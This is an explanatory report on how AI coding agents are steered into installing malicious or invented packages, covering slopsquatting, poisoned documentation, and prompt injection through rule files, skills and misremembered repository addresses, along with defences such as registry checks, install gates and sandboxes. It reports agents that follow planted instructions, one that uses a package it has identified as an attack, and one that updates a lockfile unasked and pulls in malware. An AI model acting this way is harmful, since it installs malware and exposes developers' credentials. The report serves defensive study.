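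Other people copied the repository, and the name went with it. By the time Eriksen registered the package on 14 January 2026, the name appeared in 237 repositories. About 100 were direct copies with the file in the same place, one user had put the name into more than 30 projects, and there was a Japanese translation. A model probably invented the name only once, and people then copied it without checking it.

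Eriksen then watched the downloads. A new package that nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 on its first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and none after that. `react-codeshift` got about 74 on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is reasonable, though download counts don't show whether they came from agents or curious people. The package was an empty placeholder and harmed nobody.

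The same weakness affects more than packages. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

### Malware campaigns with the slopsquatting label

Security companies have described several real attacks as slopsquatting, but there is little evidence that AI models invented the package names. In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages, which it named PhantomRaven, with over 86,000 downloads in total. Each package looked empty but listed a dependency at a web address outside npm, from which npm fetched malware during installation. The malware stole passwords and publishing tokens.

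Koi writes that the attacker chose names that AI models hallucinate, such as `unused-imports`, which resembles the genuine `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. A model could well shorten the name this way, but so could a person. ESLint, the code checker that the genuine package extends, lets developers omit the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in their settings, so the short form was already in common use. Koi describes no test in which a model suggested any of the 126 names. It also mentions infected projects whose authors had supposedly followed AI recommendations, but doesn't explain how it knew this.

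The motive is also uncertain, though people who installed the packages lost their credentials either way. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026), published by the security company Endor Labs, identified 88 more packages from the same campaign. Endor Labs later said, in an update quoted by longform.social, that a known security researcher had allegedly made the packages. According to testRigor, a software-testing company, there was no evidence that this person had used the stolen data for anything else, but the packages carried no warning that they were an experiment.

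A larger campaign followed in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls it slopsquatting in the title, but the text says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) attributes the same sentence to Paul McCarty, a researcher at OpenSourceMalware.

The second possibility fits the evidence better. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846 affected components and found that many of their names combined a few fixed terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl", with other words. A simple program can produce such names without an AI model, and Sonatype doesn't mention one. An attacker exploiting names that AI models invent would also have had to choose the ones that models repeat, and neither company reports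 any sign of that.

### How much harm has anyone documented?

The closest thing to a confirmed attack is a near miss described by Churchill, in which a coding agent recommended a malicious package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. The company requires staff to check by hand any package that an AI tool suggests. The engineer found a repository only a few days old, with almost no downloads, and did not install the package.

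This account is second-hand, and the order of events is unconfirmed. Churchill writes that the model invented the name and an attacker then registered it. But the agent might instead have found the package through a search after the attacker published it, which would be a different kind of attack. Telling the two apart would require evidence that the model was already producing the name before the package existed.

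The one malicious registration Churilov reports passes that test, because the model gave the name before the package was registered. But nobody knows whether the attacker got the name from a model or whether anyone installed the package. In the other cases, either the package was harmless or the link to an AI model is a guess. None of the cases has a known victim who installed malware because a model had invented its name.

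That doesn't prove there have been no victims. Someone who installs a malicious package on an AI tool's advice may never find out, and an investigator who later finds the package may have no record of the conversation. Still, slopsquatting is very different from account takeover. The hijacked LiteLLM releases spread within hours because people already trusted the name, whereas a slopsquatter has to wait until a model invents the same name again for someone who then installs the package.

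Better evidence may already exist in registry logs, since a registry can record every request for a package it doesn't have. Larson was discussing these logs when he suggested the word slopsquatting. They could show which missing names people and agents try to install most often, and so which would be most valuable to an attacker.

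## Can attackers steer an AI tool towards their package?

Attackers can write text that leads an AI tool to their package, instead of waiting for a model to invent a useful name, as slopsquatters do. A language model receives the user's request, the project's files and any documentation it has looked up as one long piece of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Planting instructions in that text is known as prompt injection.

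The planted text can look like ordinary guidance. Documentation often recommends packages, and developers routinely write files that tell their coding agents which packages to use. An attacker could write "Use this package for web requests" about malware, and it would read the same as a sensible rule about a good package.

For such an attack to succeed, four things have to happen:

1. The attacker publishes a malicious package.
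2. Text that favours the package reaches the AI tool.
3. The model writes the package's name in its code or in an install command.
4. A person or an agent installs the package, and its code runs.

Most experiments begin with the planted text already in the model's input and measure only step 3. Their success rates are therefore much higher than the chance that an attack would reach and compromise a randomly chosen developer.

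### Poisoned documentation

Ye and colleagues tested their ImportSnare attack on AI tools that search documentation before writing code. They took ordinary documents containing code examples and made two additions to each. One made the search more likely to select the document. The other was a comment beside an import line that recommended a package such as `matplotlib_safe` instead of matplotlib, a popular charting package.

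A real attacker can't know what people will ask, so the researchers tuned the documents on 80% of a set of programming questions and tested them on the other 20%. In the attack's best results, GPT-4o imported the planted package in 67% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 51%. Even a package called `malware_seaborn` succeeded more than 30% of the time. Names that suggested safety or a newer version usually worked better than the misspelt names used in typosquatting, because models tend to correct spelling mistakes.

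Ye and colleagues stress that the attack began to work when they had altered only 0.01% of the database, which was about 3% of the documents that mentioned matplotlib. But the highest success rates came from altering every relevant document that their practice questions turned up, which would be much harder on the open web. The researchers also built the database themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get the text onto sites the tool searches. The models are now old, and the test counted import lines, not installations.

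### Instructions that the agent always reads

A planted document has to be retrieved by a search each time somebody asks a question, whereas a coding agent loads its rule files at the start of every session. These files, with names such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, describe how a team wants its code written. Agent skills contain similar instructions for particular tasks. Both can be long and tedious to write, so many developers copy them from strangers.

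In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested altered skills on five small open models. They used Python tasks from Spracklen and colleagues' study of invented package names, and tried to make the models choose `awesome_request` instead of the genuine `requests`. First they just recommended `awesome_request` in the skill. Then they had a program rewrite the skill repeatedly and keep the changes that worked. The program wrote its additions in the style of a company security policy.

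| Model | Simple recommendation, AI-written tasks | Optimised skill, AI-written tasks | Optimised skill, Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 79% | 39% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67% | 90% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61% | 94% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 88% | 100% | 62% |

The table shows how often the generated code or install instructions included the attacker's package. The attack worked less well on questions that people had actually asked. Judging by the percentages, each test probably used only a few dozen tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

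Liu and colleagues describe the attack as hard to notice, but for these results they switched off the part of their program that rewarded inconspicuous wording. Even so, five of eight skill scanners found nothing wrong, one gave a low-severity warning and two identified the skills as malicious. The researchers then used the scanners' feedback to revise a skill for one model. Of the two scanners that had detected the malicious skills, one stopped reporting the revised skill and the other downgraded it to "suspicious". The attack still worked 66% of the time.

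The attack's success rate fell to zero when the researchers removed the package's name or disguised it heavily, though splitting the name into pieces did little to weaken the attack. To steer a model to a particular package, an attacker apparently has to leave its name in the skill in some recoverable form, where a careful reviewer could find it.

Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a variation in which the skill encourages the model to answer more speculatively, so that it invents more package names, but doesn't mention any package itself. Such a skill is harder to recognise as malicious, but the attacker no longer controls which names appear and has to predict them, like any other slopsquatter.

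### Tests on commercial agents

In October 2026, Wang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, used OpenHands, a free coding agent, and an open model to develop an instruction to plant in rule files. They then tested the same instruction on commercial agents that companies use, which they had not used to develop it.

The instruction replaced a popular package with a working imitation, such as `numpy_hl` for NumPy. The imitation printed a message when the agent's program used it, to show that the attack had succeeded. The researchers kept the imitations on a private copy of PyPI and turned off the agents' requests for confirmation.

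Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, imported the imitation in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on the package. Cursor imported it in 69% to 98%. In nearly all of these cases, the finished program also ran and used the imitation, so the study tested most of step 4 as well as step 3.

The researchers examined Claude Code's full record for the 87 tasks involving NumPy:

| What Claude Code did | Tasks |
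|---|---|
| Used the imitation and cited the rule file | 22 |
| Used the imitation without comment | 2 |
| Identified the instruction as an attack but used the imitation anyway | 3 |
| Tried the imitation, found that it wasn't installed and returned to NumPy | 33 |
| Refused because the instruction looked suspicious | 16 |
| Ignored the instruction | 11 |

Claude Code tried the imitation package in 60 of the 87 tasks but ended up using it in only 27. In the other 33, the attack failed because the package could not be imported, not because Claude Code suspected it. An agent that responded to the error by running `pip install numpy_hl` would have completed the attack.

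In the same agent software, more capable models were generally easier to steer, probably because they follow written instructions more faithfully. Better models may therefore not solve the problem unless developers also train them to question such instructions. Popular packages were harder to replace. For example, with GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, the attack succeeded in 98% of tasks for the data package pandas but only 39% for NumPy.

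The attack was also much weaker in larger projects, succeeding only 19% of the time on 43 tasks that involved changing several files in an existing project. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code dilutes the planted instruction. Liu and colleagues likewise found that longer skills usually weakened their attack. Much professional programming involves existing projects, so 19% may be a better guide to everyday risk than the figures for short, self-contained tasks, but 43 tasks is a small sample.

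Rule files are hard to screen because harmless ones also consist of instructions. The researchers tried five prompt-injection detectors on 100 malicious and 100 harmless files. One detector missed every malicious file, and the one that caught the most still missed 20% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones.

### Waiting at the wrong address

An attacker can also put the instructions at an address the assistant is likely to visit by mistake. A GitHub repository's address includes its owner's name, but people usually remember only the project's name. For example, a developer might ask an assistant to clone (download a copy of) `librepods`, which belongs to the account `kavishdevar`. Models often guess that the address is `librepods/librepods`, and anyone could have registered the `librepods` account before researchers did.

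Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call this HalluSquatting. They asked six models, without letting them search, for the command to clone each of ten projects created in 2025. The models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers, compared with 0.9% for five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018. In 27% of answers about the newer projects, an attacker could have registered the owner's name that the model gave.

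The researchers then tested the whole attack with `librepods`. They added a script and instructions that encouraged the assistant to run it. The script searched the computer for stored credentials, which in the test were fake, and sent them to the researchers. Each assistant had 20 attempts:

| Assistant | Cloned the researchers' copy | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 | 5 (25%) |
| Cursor's command-line tool | 17 | 6 (30%) |
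| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4 (20%) |
| Windsurf | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 (35%) |
| Cline | 11 | 9 (45%) |

Some assistants read the project's instructions immediately after cloning it and ran the script without another request. Others did so only when the user asked an ordinary question, such as how to run the project. This reflects how agents normally work. Daniel Vaughan's *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), which covers a separate paper on altered setup instructions, notes that a coding agent typically starts on a new repository by reading its instructions and running the install command.

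With only 20 attempts on one project, four successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The results also depend heavily on whether the assistant searches the web first. In separate tests of Cursor's command-line tool, 93.4% of addresses were correct after a search, compared with 0.9% without one. On the newer projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a wrong address 71.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5, which searched more often and checked its answers, never did. The 20% to 65% range shows that the attack worked on real products, but it is weak evidence of how often the attack would work today, because newer models have replaced many of those tested.

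### The same mistake with skills

Spira and colleagues found even higher rates for OpenClaw, a free personal AI assistant, and two related programs. Users can ask these programs to install skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace with more than 56,000 skills. The second most downloaded was `skill-vetter`, a tool for checking whether other skills are safe. When the researchers asked OpenClaw to install it, in 38 of 40 attempts the assistant tried to install `vetter`, a name nobody had registered. The researchers attribute this to ClawHub's installation guide, which repeats the word "skill" so often that models seem to treat it as filler.

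Across 14 skills, OpenClaw chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts (91%). But the researchers picked many of these skills because their names were likely to cause mistakes, so this rate doesn't apply to ClawHub as a whole.

In the full test, the assistants carried out the planted instructions in 40% to 100% of attempts, with ten attempts for each combination of assistant, model and type of attack. GPT-5.4 Codex had the lowest rate. It inspected the skill's scripts and sometimes refused to run them.

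For safety, the researchers published only harmless copies on ClawHub and added the malicious parts later on their own computer. ClawHub pointed out in its reply that the test had therefore bypassed its security scans. It agreed that wrong names were a supply-chain risk and said it was considering whether to reserve the most dangerous ones.

Most other companies regarded the problem as someone else's responsibility. GitHub replied that letting people register available names was expected behaviour. Cursor said its bug-bounty programme excluded prompt injection. Anthropic said the assistants were other companies' products and referred the researchers to its team for model behaviour. Google filed a bug with the team responsible.

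### A new kind of dependency

A skill is like a package in that a stranger writes it, other people install it by name, and it may include scripts that run on their computers. It can also include instructions for the agent to install ordinary packages, which become dependencies that no person chose. A vulnerability scanner that reads only the lockfile wouldn't examine the skill.

Skill marketplaces have weaker checks than the main package registries. Anyone with a week-old account can publish on ClawHub, according to *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Another catalogue, SkillsMP, lists more than 1.7 million skills collected automatically from public GitHub repositories.

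Attackers already use familiar tricks in these marketplaces. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which attackers published skills with names similar to those of popular ones. Automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and gave them good reviews, much like the accounts behind fake GitHub stars, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category. Spira and colleagues cite a count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported cloned skills that later turned malicious. A check at installation could have missed the danger, as in the event-stream attack.

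Models invent skill names as well as package names. Yuan and colleagues sent 15,000 requests to 12 combinations of models and agents, most of which could search the web. On average, about 36% of the distinct skill names each combination recommended didn't exist. For questions from developer forums, the average was 43.1%. Searching helped less than it did with repositories, because a search for an invented name like `file-system-operations` returns many pages about file systems, which show that the phrase is meaningful but not that anyone has published a skill under that name.

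These percentages are based on distinct names rather than answers, so an agent that rarely recommends anything can still have a high rate. Claude Code named no skill for 91% of requests, but 81 of the 234 names it gave were invented.

The paper's totals also conflict. The counts for the 12 combinations add up to 18,338 invented names, but elsewhere the paper reports only 5,669 different ones, 93% of which came from a single combination. Even if all 12 had produced every remaining name, the counts would add up to only about 10,000. The true rates may therefore be considerably lower than 36%.

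It is easier to show that a model repeats an invented name, which is what makes the name useful to an attacker. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name an average of 7.8 times in ten runs of the same request. The researchers then registered a harmless skill under one such name, `classification-model-builder`. Claude Code recommended the name and, when they asked it to install the skill, found their repository and did so. This shows that an attacker could use this method, but it was a single demonstration with a request already known to produce the name.

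An unregistered name can also come from a trustworthy source. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes an instruction file from Clerk, which sells login systems, that contained a command for a package missing from the registry. Anybody able to register the name would have controlled what an agent installed, even though no attacker had planted the instruction.

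### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is still little public evidence that real attackers use text to make AI tools choose their packages. The best-documented campaign is PromptMink, which the security company ReversingLabs attributes to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) counts more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months.

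The attackers' bait packages, such as `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects. They listed many popular, genuine packages as dependencies, along with one or two malicious ones that stole passwords and keys. The bait packages themselves contained no malware, so a scan of one alone would have found nothing malicious, as with `function-color`.

This arrangement also let the attackers recover quickly. When npm removed one malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait package to use it. The bait kept whatever reputation it had built up. They later moved the malware into compiled files, which are much harder for a language model to read than ordinary JavaScript.

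Pezo thinks the intended victims may have been AI coding agents, because the attackers published so many packages with such boastful descriptions. That is plausible, but people also read descriptions when choosing packages, and ReversingLabs had previously linked the same group to fake job interviews aimed at human developers. The report has no evidence that the wording worked better on models than on people.

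Pezo found two signs that AI tools had used the bait. In January 2026 a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed. In February a commit listing Claude Opus as a co-author added the bait package to `openpaw-graveyard`, an automated cryptocurrency trader, and the malware came with it as a transitive dependency.

The commit is strong evidence that an AI tool was involved in adding the malware to a real project. It doesn't show whether Claude found the package itself or the developer asked for it by name. Zora's post is weaker evidence, since it is the bot's own account of its work. Two cases are too few to support Pezo's claim that the group has had more success with coding agents than with people.

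Attackers have also tried giving agents direct instructions. In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security reported an instruction file meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. The file is evidence of an attempt, but not that Codex installed anything.

A malicious package can also change an agent's instructions after it is installed. NVIDIA's security researchers showed that a malicious dependency could use an `AGENTS.md` file to influence what Codex did next. This attack requires the attacker to be running code on the machine already, but the planted instructions could affect code that the developer later publishes, and so reach people who never installed the original package. The TanStack malware used Claude Code's project settings in a related way.

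## What checks can be put between an AI tool and the install command?

Planted text and invented package names do little harm until a person or an agent runs an install command. A check just before installation can stop an attack however the model chose the package.

### Asking the registry

The most obvious check is whether the name exists in the registry. For PyPI, `pip index versions <name>` either lists the package's releases or returns an error. This check is useful even though installing a missing package would fail anyway, because models also write names into manifests and instruction files, where a missing name can go unnoticed until an attacker registers it. The name `react-codeshift` had spread to 237 repositories before anyone registered it.

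YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built to block outdated versions, also checks that packages exist before an agent can save a manifest. In their example, an agent tries to add `numpyfast`, which isn't on PyPI, and YUL rejects the change and prompts the agent for a real package. They also told Claude Code to add a made-up Java package without looking it up, as a planted instruction might. Claude Code tried to add it, and YUL blocked the edit. This was a single demonstration, but YUL is an ordinary program, so it applies the same rule whatever text an attacker has planted.

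It is unclear how often current agents need this check. The paper on altered setup instructions that Daniel Vaughan discussed, by Aadesh Bagmar and Pushkar Saraf, includes a project that used Celery, a tool for running background jobs. The project's documentation didn't name the package, but all seven models inferred the right name in every run. Celery is very well known, though, so this was an easy case.

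In a report also called *Slopsquatting*, Sean Park (2025) of the security company Trend Micro found that agents invented about half as many package names as models working alone. Park ran only ten tasks, chosen because they had produced the most invented names. Some asked for libraries that PyPI doesn't have, such as "GraphitORM", so an agent that followed the request had to name a missing package. Cursor did best but still made mistakes, even with what Park calls real-time validation. The three services added to Cursor provided documentation, step-by-step reasoning and web search, but not a direct registry lookup, so the result shows the limits of searching and doesn't test an existence check.

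An existence check fails once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small coding models that run on a user's own computer and a program that judged packages by their registry details. The program flagged 179 of 823 package mentions as suspicious. About half of the flagged names were on PyPI, so an existence check would have accepted them.

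The paper's description of these as squatted names or low-quality lookalikes is too strong. One of them, `taskgraph`, belongs to Mozilla. Another, `pil`, accounted for 36 of the 179 flags, and the models probably meant Pillow, an image package that Python code loads as `PIL`. The results are better evidence that models name the wrong real package than that attackers registered the names.

### Giving the model a list

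Some defences try to stop the model from writing a bad package name. One of them, retrieval, searches a list of real packages for ones that suit the task and adds them to the prompt. In August 2026, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared retrieval with six other methods on 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. The retrieval program supplied five packages from the registry for each task.

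In Python, retrieval cut invented names from 24.7% of all packages mentioned to 11.5%. Asking the model to check and revise its own answer lowered the rate only to 19.0%. Retrieval also worked well in Ruby and Rust, but in JavaScript it raised the average rate by 12.7 percentage points. The increase is odd, because a model that copied real names from the list should have invented fewer. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or search settings.

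All eight models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Even with retrieval, they invented Python package names at nearly twice the highest rate (5.95%) that Churilov measured for leading models with no defence. The two studies used different tasks and counting rules, so the comparison is rough, but results from such small models can't show how much retrieval would help a leading model.

The researchers also tried prompts that told the model to use a made-up package. With no defence, Gemma 4B invented 77.2% of the Python packages it named on these prompts. Retrieval cut that to 11.4%, but in JavaScript it only cut the rate from 88.6% to 71.1%.

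Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a stricter method that makes it impossible for the model to write an unlisted name after `pip install`. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, or token. While the model is writing a package name, PackMonitor compares these tokens with a list $P$ of allowed names. If $s$ is the part of the name written so far and $v$ is a possible next token, then

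$$\Pr(v \mid s) = 0 \quad \text{unless some name in } P \text{ begins with } sv$$

The model can end the name only when $s$ is a complete name on the list. For example, a model might start to write `google-protobuf`, which isn't on PyPI, because the Python module is called `google.protobuf`. PackMonitor removes every token that could lead only to an unlisted name, so the model has to pick a different token.

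In tests on five open models, allowing only package names found on PyPI cut the share of answers with an invented name from between 1.8% and 11.6% to zero, as the design guarantees. The average answer took between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds longer. The tests did not measure whether the model chose the right package, and blocking an invented name may push it towards a real but unrelated one.

Whoever runs the model has to install PackMonitor, so most users of commercial tools can't add it themselves. Liu and colleagues also tested it only on `pip install` commands in chat answers, not on manifests or coding agents.

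### Changing the model itself

Retraining can make a model invent fewer package names, but it can also make it worse at coding. In an earlier experiment that the PackMonitor paper cites, retraining cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. Newer methods try to change the model less.

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only five components of each model, the ones that most affected its preference for invented package names over real ones. They trained these components on 50 prompts that often produced invented names, aiming to make those names less likely, keep real names likely and leave everything else unchanged. Without the part of the training that protected real names, the share of answers naming at least one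 real package fell from 82% to 15%. The model had mostly stopped recommending packages, which also lowers the rate of invented names but makes the tool useless.

On new prompts of the same difficult kind, the full method cut the share of invented package names from 44% to 15%. When the models wrote code instead of recommending packages, the rate fell only from about 26% to 23%. Most people use these tools to write code, so they would probably see something closer to the smaller improvement.

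Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain output. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) do this in a loop. Their program collects the model's answers, checks the package names against PyPI, and trains the model to avoid the invented ones and keep the real ones. It then rewords the prompts to find more mistakes. This cut invented names by 88% on prompts the model had not seen in training, without hurting its results on standard coding tests.

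### How a registered name corrupts the list

These methods all need a list of real packages, which normally comes from the registry, where attackers can add names. If an attacker registers `numpyfast` and describes it as a faster package for numerical work, retrieval may recommend it, because the search matches the task against the attacker's description. PackMonitor will allow the name once somebody updates its list. Keeping an old list would block `numpyfast`, but also every legitimate new package.

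The effect of model editing and unlearning depends on whether the training happens before an attacker registers the package name. Registering `numpyfast` doesn't undo the training of a model that has already learned to avoid it. But if the attacker registers the name first, the training program may count it as a real package and train the model to keep recommending it.

The model-editing study by Liu and colleagues partly avoids this by counting a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. An attacker who waits to see which names a new model invents will register them too late to pass. The rule doesn't exclude malware registered before the cutoff, perhaps under a name an older model invented. It also treats every legitimate package first released after the cutoff as invented.

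### What agents notice without help

Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of coding agent and model by asking each to set up a project and install its dependencies. They had altered the project's files in various ways, and counted a success only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing anything. They also wrote a separate program, or gate, to check install commands. The table combines the results for all nine:

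| What the researchers planted | Runs in which the agent caught it | Did the gate catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling, such as `tranformers` | 268 of 270 | Yes |
| A plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 | Yes |
| An untrusted package source, hidden in the requirements file | 25 of 90 | Yes |
| A version with a known flaw | 0 of 270 | Yes |
| An error message recommending an unrelated real package | 90 of 90 | No |

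Agents were good at spotting bad package names but poor at spotting bad sources, and they never refused to install a vulnerable version. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the package. A warning after installation is still useful for an ordinary flaw, because the developer can upgrade before releasing the product, but it is too late for malware that runs during installation.

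The same model could behave very differently in different agents. Opus 4.8 refused to use an untrusted package server on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the server was on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, never refusing in Claude Code but refusing in 10 of 10 runs in Copilot. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Opus's refusals in Claude Code to the agent's pause before each command, and Sonnet's refusals in Copilot to its built-in security instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the test can't confirm either because switching agents changes many things at once.

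Instructions helped only with the danger they mentioned. Telling OpenAI's models to look for suspicious sources made them much better at finding a hidden one, but they still installed a vulnerable version every time. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known flaws increased its refusals of a vulnerable package from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. PinTrace found that supplying version data from outside the model also helps.

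### A gate the model can't skip

Several coding agents support hooks, which are programs that run automatically at fixed points, such as before each command. A hook can block the command and send the model the reason. Bagmar and Saraf's gate is a hook of about 400 lines for Claude Code. It checks the spelling of each package name, whether the package exists, and its age, source and known flaws. It also checks for package sources hidden in requirements files or pip's settings.

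The gate caught 10 of the 11 attacks. It missed the error message that recommended `data-utils`, because that package was real and had nothing obviously wrong with it. The agents all caught that attack by noticing where the recommendation came from, so the gate and the model each catch some attacks the other misses.

These results are promising but probably overstate how well the gate works, since Bagmar and Saraf built it to catch these particular attacks. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages, including `tomli`, whose name is one letter away from `toml`. Less popular packages might cause more false alarms. The gate also checks only `pip install` commands, so an agent that runs `uv sync`, which installs the packages listed in the project's files, would bypass it.

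Some companies offer tools that check packages for known malware. Sharma and colleagues describe two, Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, which wrap the package manager and block any package listed in a malware database. Neither tool can block a malicious release that nobody has reported yet.

A gate also has to give a reason that the model will accept. YUL sometimes suggested releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs DeepSeek flagged a possible prompt injection. In one of those runs, it wrongly concluded that "v7 doesn't exist". Opus never flagged a possible injection. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode passed on YUL's message without identifying its source.

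Rules can also conflict. YUL requires the newest release, which a cooldown would block. A team that used both couldn't add a package for a few days after each release. A better rule would require the newest release that has passed the cooldown and has no known flaw.

### One request through a gate

Suppose an agent is writing a script that downloads some figures, processes them and encrypts the result. It proposes this command:

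```
pip install requests numpyfast cryptography==41.0.3
```

The agent gave no version for `requests`, so the gate first finds out which one pip would install. Say that it is 2.34.2, with no reported problems, and that the team refuses packages less than 90 days old. The gate then runs four checks:

| Check | `requests` 2.34.2 | `numpyfast` | `cryptography` 41.0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the package on PyPI? | Yes | No | Yes |
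| Is it at least 90 days old? | Yes | Not checked | Yes |
| Does a database list this release as malware? | No | Not checked | No |
| Does this release have known flaws? | No | Not checked | Yes |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

All three packages are in one command, so the gate blocks the whole command and returns the reasons. The agent replaces `numpyfast` with the real NumPy and requests a version of `cryptography` without known flaws. The gate checks the new command, and ideally every transitive dependency, before letting pip run.

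Now suppose an attacker registered `numpyfast` the day before. The package would exist, have no known flaws and appear in no malware database. Only the age rule would stop it, and the attacker could get past that by waiting 90 days. `function-flag`, for example, stayed on npm for over two years. The age rule would also have accepted the malicious axios releases, because axios itself was an old package.

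### Approved lists and private mirrors

A company can keep its own list of approved packages, and registering a name on a public registry doesn't add it to that list. A gate can refuse any package that isn't on the list, and PackMonitor can use the list instead of the whole of PyPI. The company can also run a private mirror, a server that holds copies of approved packages, and block its developers' machines from reaching the public registries. An agent that requests `numpyfast` from the mirror then gets an error, even if the attacker registered the name years ago. Without the block, an agent can follow an instruction to use another source.

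The drawback is that somebody has to approve each new package and its transitive dependencies. This may be manageable for established projects, since Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 1.3% of agents' pull requests, though that is probably an undercount. It is harder for teams that often start new projects. Approval also has to cover particular versions, because if the mirror automatically copies every new release of an approved package, it will copy a hijacked one too.

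### Sandboxes without credentials

A sandbox limits the damage when a bad package gets through. It is an isolated environment, such as a disposable container, that can't reach the rest of the computer. Park recommends installing AI-suggested packages in one, resetting it after each run and allowing network connections only to approved addresses.

The sandbox should also contain no valuable credentials. Agents normally inherit the developer's access, including keys for cloud services and settings for publishing code. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the planted package read the names of these settings and sent them to the researchers. Malware in a sandbox without credentials would have much less to steal and couldn't use the developer's accounts to spread. If an agent needs to publish its work, a separate program outside the sandbox can do that after a review.

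A package that behaves normally in a sandbox may still be unsafe to ship. The event-stream malware acted only inside the Copay app, so an ordinary test would have missed it.

### Asking a person

Park also recommends that a person approve any new or unfamiliar package. No published study seems to have measured how carefully people review the packages agents propose, and Bagmar and Saraf did not compare their agents with human developers. Manual checks can work, as when the engineer at Softjourn rejected a malicious package, but that is one case.

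Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers miss many problems. Bagmar and Saraf found `tdqm`, a misspelling of the progress-bar package `tqdm`, in more than 960 requirements files on GitHub. The option that adds another package source appears in about 6,900 files, often for good reasons, so a reviewer may well treat it as normal. Both counts include copied projects.

People are also likely to pay less attention if agents ask too often. At the rate Bloom reported, a developer who had to approve every install would get about 350 requests a month. Bagmar and Saraf's gate wrongly flagged 0.5% of popular packages. If a gate handled routine installs and passed on only that share, the developer would get about two requests a month. The real number would be higher, because agents also install less popular packages and some alarms would be justified.

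The approval request has to show what the person is approving. A command such as `pip install -r requirements.txt` doesn't show which packages will be installed or where they come from, so Bagmar and Saraf recommend that agents display the file's contents before running it. A model could also add its own assessment. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 to review a setup it had just completed, it identified the malicious package in all ten runs, but it had already installed the package.

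## What can registries and package managers stop by default?

Gates and private mirrors protect only the teams that set them up. Everyone else relies on what the registry and the package manager do by default.

Those defaults matter more when AI agents install packages. During the LiteLLM attack, an AI coding agent decided to update the lockfile of a company's unmonitored machine-learning experiment, which used LiteLLM. The update downloaded and ran the malware, according to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, and only an unusual load on the system revealed the infection. The old lockfile would have kept the malicious version out. The project used the Python package manager uv, whose option to ignore recent releases would also have skipped that version, which was less than three hours old. A person who updates once a month would probably not have updated in those three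 hours anyway, but an agent may update whenever a task seems to call for it.

However, an agent that writes its own npm commands can relax the defaults with command-line flags, which take priority over every settings file according to npm's *Config* documentation. A check outside the model's control would have to look for such flags.

### The defaults in late 2026

According to Robert, pnpm 11 came out on 28 April 2026 and npm 12 on 8 July. pnpm 12 has since come out, and its lead maintainer, Kochan, writes in *pnpm 12.0* that it keeps version 11's settings. The comparison below draws on npm's documentation and on pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* and *Mitigating supply chain attacks*.

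| | npm 12 | pnpm 11 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Install script that nobody has approved | Skips it with a warning | Stops the installation |
| What an approval covers | One version of the package | The package name, including later versions |
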